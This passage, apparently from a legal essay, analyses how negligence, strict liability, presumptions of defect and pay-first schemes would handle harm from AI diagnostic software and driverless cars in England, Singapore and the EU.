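Depending on the record, the best rule in the model might be negligence, strict liability, comparative fault, a continuous warranty, a safe harbour that protects defendants who meet set conditions, or no liability at all. Enterprise liability and no-fault compensation are ways to change who is liable or how compensation is funded. The model therefore does not settle the disagreement between Benny Chan and Sie, and it supports Gary Chan's fault rule only conditionally, because fault-based liability is most attractive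 when a court can find out what happened.

Developers can influence that, because they design the log as well as the AI. Alex Chan calls this "algorithmic defensive design". For example, a developer might make its system issue so many warnings that the log always contains one the patient can be blamed for ignoring. A regulator that wanted to rely on fault might therefore have to specify what the log must contain.

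### The review in England and Wales

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 gives England and Wales the kind of statute that Singapore lacks. Its problems suggest what a new regime would have to fix. The Law Commission's *Product Liability* (2025) opened an official review of that law, and its terms of reference describe the Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI.

The Act does not clearly cover software that a customer downloads, and even when it applies, proving a defect can be difficult. A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. For the missed tumour, a court would have to decide how accurate people are entitled to expect the software to be. If the software misses fewer cancers than two human readers do, the manufacturer can argue that nobody was entitled to expect more, so the patient could lose under strict liability too.

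AI also fits awkwardly into a test designed for ordinary goods. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), the legal scholar Mindy Duffourc argues that AI products have "behavior", while the traditional test is for a static condition. A court can compare a doctor's behaviour with a reasonable doctor's, but there is no equivalent standard for a product. A related problem is that defects are assessed under the 1987 Act as of the time the product is supplied, although later updates may make software better or worse.

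The Law Commission's *Product liability* makes provisional proposals, which are open for consultation from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. They would treat software and AI systems as products, including when customers download them, and clarify who is liable after someone substantially modifies a product. For cases with exceptional evidential difficulties, the paper proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect and a mechanism for sharing risk. The presumption could help the pedestrian hit by a car for no discoverable reason, because the manufacturer would have to show that the car was not defective.

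The commission would keep the existing defences but update them for digital products. It expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027, and Parliament would then decide whether to act on them. Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* suggests the recommendations could significantly affect patients' claims, since the NHS and private providers increasingly use new technologies.

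A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considers the common law flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. Gary Chan takes a similar view of negligence in medicine. The taskforce's view is compatible with the commission's review, since judges may be able to adapt existing doctrines case by case and still lack the power to rewrite a statute's definition of a product.

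## Proving fault and causation when the system is opaque

A fault rule compensates people only if they can prove fault, and AI can make that difficult. In the case of the missed tumour, the patient has to establish what went wrong inside the software, whether someone's carelessness explains it, and whether the harm would have happened anyway. In the abstract of his later healthcare article, Chan names the "opacity and non-explainability of medical AI" as a challenge and asks how the rules on breach and causation should respond to AI, but he does not commit to an answer there.

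### What went wrong inside the software

Diagnostic software could fail to mark a tumour for several reasons. The training data may have contained too few small tumours, which would suggest a claim against the developer. The hospital's scanner may have produced images unlike those in the training data, which would suggest a claim against the hospital. Or someone may have set the software to mark only the most suspicious spots to reduce false alarms.

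As with a driverless car, reading the code may not settle which explanation is right. Some tools produce a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the result. A map might show that a rib beside the tumour strongly influenced the result, but not whether better training would have prevented this.

Experts could learn more by testing the software. Developers usually lock medical software after training, so the same version should normally give the same result for the same scan. An expert could enlarge the tumour in the image, or make the image look as if it came from another scanner, and see when the software starts to mark the tumour. A court may not need a full explanation of how the network works if it knows that the software fails on this hospital's images. But these tests are possible only if somebody has kept the scan and the version of the software used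 that day.

Opacity also affects some claims more than others. If the radiologist never looked at the scan, the patient can prove that without knowing anything about the network. A claim that the hospital skipped its tests depends mostly on the hospital's paperwork. An explanation of the error is most necessary for a claim that the developer trained the software badly. Opacity therefore tends to steer claims towards doctors and hospitals, even when the developer made the mistake.

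### Whether carelessness explains it

Suppose the patient learns that the software failed because the tumour was small and faint. This does not prove negligence, since even a carefully built system misses some tumours. It is also unclear what a court should compare the software with. A radiologist would make different mistakes. A rival product might have marked this tumour, but two systems that are each 99% accurate can fail on different patients. A single disagreement therefore does not show that either developer was careless.

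A pattern of errors is better evidence than a single error. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, suggests that claimants use data showing repeated failures of the same kind. If the software had missed similar tumours at three other hospitals and the developer knew, this patient's case would look more like a known risk that nobody had dealt with than bad luck.

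Berz also discusses a doctor who does not investigate further after a tool fails to flag a brain tumour. If a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, had recommended the tool, relying on it would ordinarily be reasonable. That reliance would be harder to defend if the tool was not meant for such cases, if nobody had tested it on similar patients, or if other clinical evidence suggested a tumour. A court can establish all of these facts without understanding how the network works, which supports the argument that ordinary negligence law can handle such cases.

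### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

The patient must show that proper care would have found the tumour earlier and that earlier treatment would have led to a better outcome. The second point is a medical question, and the software makes little difference to it.

The patient will find it harder to show that proper care would have found the tumour when the careless act happened long before the scan. If the hospital bought the software without testing it, the patient must show that tests would have revealed the weakness. The patient must also show that the hospital would then have chosen another product or told its radiologists to look harder, and that this step would have caught the tumour.

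Statistics may not be enough to prove causation. Suppose a careless update raised the share of small tumours that the software missed from 10% to 15%. Out of every 100 patients with such tumours, the software now misses 15, but it would have missed 10 of them anyway. On these figures alone, a patient whose tumour was missed has a one-in-three chance of being among the five whom the update affected, which falls short of the balance of probabilities. If the share had risen to 25%, the chance would be 60%.

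This is called the "doubling of the risk" approach because the probability of causation passes one half once the risk has more than doubled. Berz reports that an English court considered it in *XYZ v Schering*, a case about oral contraceptives and cardiovascular injury. Judges remain reluctant to treat population statistics as proof of what happened to one person.

The calculation also assumes that the update only added errors. It might have corrected some and introduced others, in which case it affected more than five of the 15. A more direct test is to run the old version of the software on the patient's scan. If the old version marks the tumour, the patient has strong evidence that the update caused the software to miss it. Nobody can repeat a radiologist's reading in this way, so on this point AI could make causation easier to prove than it is with human doctors, provided the old version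 still exists.

### Missing records

If the hospital or developer has not kept the evidence, a court may be able to draw an adverse inference, resolving some of the uncertainty against the party that failed to keep it. Berz bases this argument on English cases that did not involve AI. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise assessments, so the court viewed the claimant's evidence more favourably and the employer's more sceptically.

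Courts do not automatically draw an inference from missing evidence. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, the defendant did not produce a call log but had no duty to keep one, and the court declined to draw the inference the claimant wanted. Berz concludes that a court should ask whether a breach of duty explains the missing evidence, and whether that duty was meant to protect this kind of information.

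How long a hospital must keep its logs depends on which law imposes the duty. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. In the missed-tumour case, another doctor finds the cancer after a year. A hospital that deleted its logs after seven months might have complied with the Act, and the patient would need to rely on a longer duty in other law, such as the rules on medical records. Singapore is outside the Act, so a patient there would have to rely on those other duties.

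Complete records may not help either, because they might show only that the software received the scan and marked nothing, which the patient already knew. Berz would go further and let courts adjust what they expect of a claimant when the use of AI has caused the lack of evidence, so that a defendant who uses a black box may not "hide inside it". That seems fair if the hospital could have bought software that kept better records, but less fair if no available product could have explained the error, because the hospital has then withheld nothing. Either way, the burden of proof would formally stay with the patient.

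### Accidents that suggest negligence

A court can sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"). The phrase goes back to *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a pedestrian. The pedestrian could not say what had gone wrong inside, but barrels do not normally fall out of windows when handled carefully. The claimant generally has to show that the accident would not ordinarily happen without negligence and that the defendant controlled whatever caused it. There must also be no evidence of how the accident happened.

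English courts have used this reasoning in medicine. In *Cassidy v Ministry of Health*, a man who went into hospital with two stiff fingers had four when he left. In *Saunders v Leeds Western Health Authority*, a four-year-old girl's heart stopped during a routine hip operation, and the judge accepted evidence that a fit child's heart does not stop in this way if the anaesthetic and surgical teams take proper care.

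A patient injured by AI, like a patient under anaesthetic, cannot know what happened. An inference of negligence would also spare the patient from having to compare the software with a human or a rival product. The hospital might argue that it did not control a system someone else had trained, but it chose where to use the software and could have switched it off. Recent decisions also give some support to this approach. In *Thomas v Curley*, a patient suffered a bile duct injury away from the site of an operation, and the Court of Appeal held that this called for an explanation. The judges denied that they were applying *res ipsa loquitur*, although their reasoning was similar.

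But a missed tumour is weak evidence of negligence or of a defect. Berz doubts that res ipsa loquitur will often work for AI, partly for this reason and partly because developers, hospitals and clinicians share control. Courts doubted its use in medicine long before AI. In *Ratcliffe v Plymouth and Torbay Health Authority*, where a patient developed an unexplained neurological problem after a spinal anaesthetic, one judge thought the doctrine had usually served its purpose by the time both sides had called experts. A defendant can also defeat the inference by showing that it took reasonable care, even if it cannot explain the accident. Since so much depends on the judge, lawyers would find it hard to advise a patient whether to settle.

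The doctrine would work best for an error that no competent reader would make, such as missing a tumour the size of a fist. But if a radiologist also read that scan, the patient could sue over the radiologist's reading instead. The doctrine would be more useful where the software read the scan alone. Even then, it would establish only negligence, and the patient would still have to prove that the delayed diagnosis made the cancer worse.

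### Changing the burden of proof by statute

Parliament could help victims more directly by making the defendant disprove part of the claim. Singapore is considering this for autonomous vehicles. The Ministry of Transport opened a public consultation on 4 May 2026 (*Launch of Public Consultation on Singapore’s Legislative Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). It wants to build on its regulatory sandbox, under which companies test these vehicles, and plans to bring a bill to Parliament in 2027.

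The consultation paper distinguishes the "entity in-charge of AV technology", the fleet operator and the human operators. It assumes that companies will run the cars in fleets and individuals will not own them. To help victims who have trouble proving their case, it raises the possibility of a statutory presumption that the vehicle was defective and caused the accident. Its questions also cover safe harbours and a rule under which one party would pay the victim first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

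A presumption changes who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The table compares the main possibilities for a pedestrian hit by a driverless car. It leaves out defences such as contributory negligence.

| Rule | What the pedestrian must prove | How the defendant can win |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Carelessness that caused the injury | Show that the evidence is too weak |
| Negligence with a presumption of fault | That the car caused the injury | Prove that it took reasonable care |
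| Strict liability for defects | A defect that caused the injury | Show that the evidence is too weak |
| Strict liability with a presumption of defect and causation | An accident involving the car, and an injury | Prove that the car was sound or that a defect did not cause the accident |
| Strict liability without a defect requirement | That the car caused the injury | Show that the car did not cause the injury |

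A presumption of defect does not prove that a company was careless, because a careful company can still produce a defective car. Its effect would depend on whether the new law made someone liable for the defect even if they were not at fault.

The burden on defendants would also depend on what they had to disprove. A company accused of carelessness could produce its test results and maintenance records, but one that had to prove its car was sound might need to explain why the car failed to brake, which could require expensive experts and the disclosure of trade secrets. If nobody could explain the failure, the company would lose, so in the most opaque cases a rebuttable presumption of defect could work much like strict liability without a defect requirement.

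### Paying first and arguing later

The Singapore Academy of Law (2026) invited 16 lawyers and legal academics to discuss the proposals. Its response, dated 30 June, reports their opinions, not the academy's position.

The personal injury and insurance lawyers largely wanted the fleet operator to pay first. An injured pedestrian would have to prove only that the car caused the injury, whether the problem was bad software or a hacker. The operator and its suppliers would then settle the cost among themselves. Most of these lawyers thought this would make a presumption unnecessary. They also opposed safe harbours in civil claims because a company's compliance with testing rules would not help the person its car had hit.

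The same lawyers rejected a no-fault scheme, fearing fraud and unsustainable insurance costs, and wanted to keep the present fault-based system. That is hard to combine with sparing the pedestrian from having to prove fault, because the operator would then be strictly liable to the pedestrian, even if fault later decides which company bears the cost. A bill that merely kept the existing negligence rules would not achieve what the lawyers wanted for victims.

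Paying first also leaves the system opaque, but it shifts the problem to someone better able to handle it. A fleet operator can insist on access to logs when it signs a contract with a technology company, whereas a pedestrian has no contract with either. The lawyers also wanted proof of adequate insurance before any car could go on the road, and worried that a company allowed to insure itself might leave claims to a local subsidiary that had no money to pay them.

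The government does not appear to have published its response to the consultation. The Ministry of Transport's *First Reading of Land Transport and Related Matters (No. 2) Bill* (2026) introduced an interim measure on 8 September. It would let trials on public roads continue until the end of 2028, the year Waymo plans to launch a driverless taxi service in Singapore, according to *Autonomous vehicles in Singapore* (2026), an article by NTUC, the country's trade union confederation. Berita Harian's *Pemerintah sasar perkenal undang-undang kenderaan berautonomi pada 2027* (2026) reported on 7 October that the minister of state Baey Yam Keng still expected to introduce the main legislation in 2027.

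There may be few local accidents to learn from before then. Lim (2026) reports in the CNA article *Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA's first report* that the Land Transport Authority recorded seven incidents between July and early December. None caused injury or death, although the authorities considered two to be breaches of traffic rules.

A presumption of causation and a pay-first rule would both be hard to apply to the missed tumour, because the patient was already ill. Under a pay-first rule, the patient would still have to show that an earlier diagnosis would have helped. A presumption of causation would remove that burden, but the hospital might then have to prove that the cancer was already untreatable a year earlier, and pay if the medical evidence was inconclusive.
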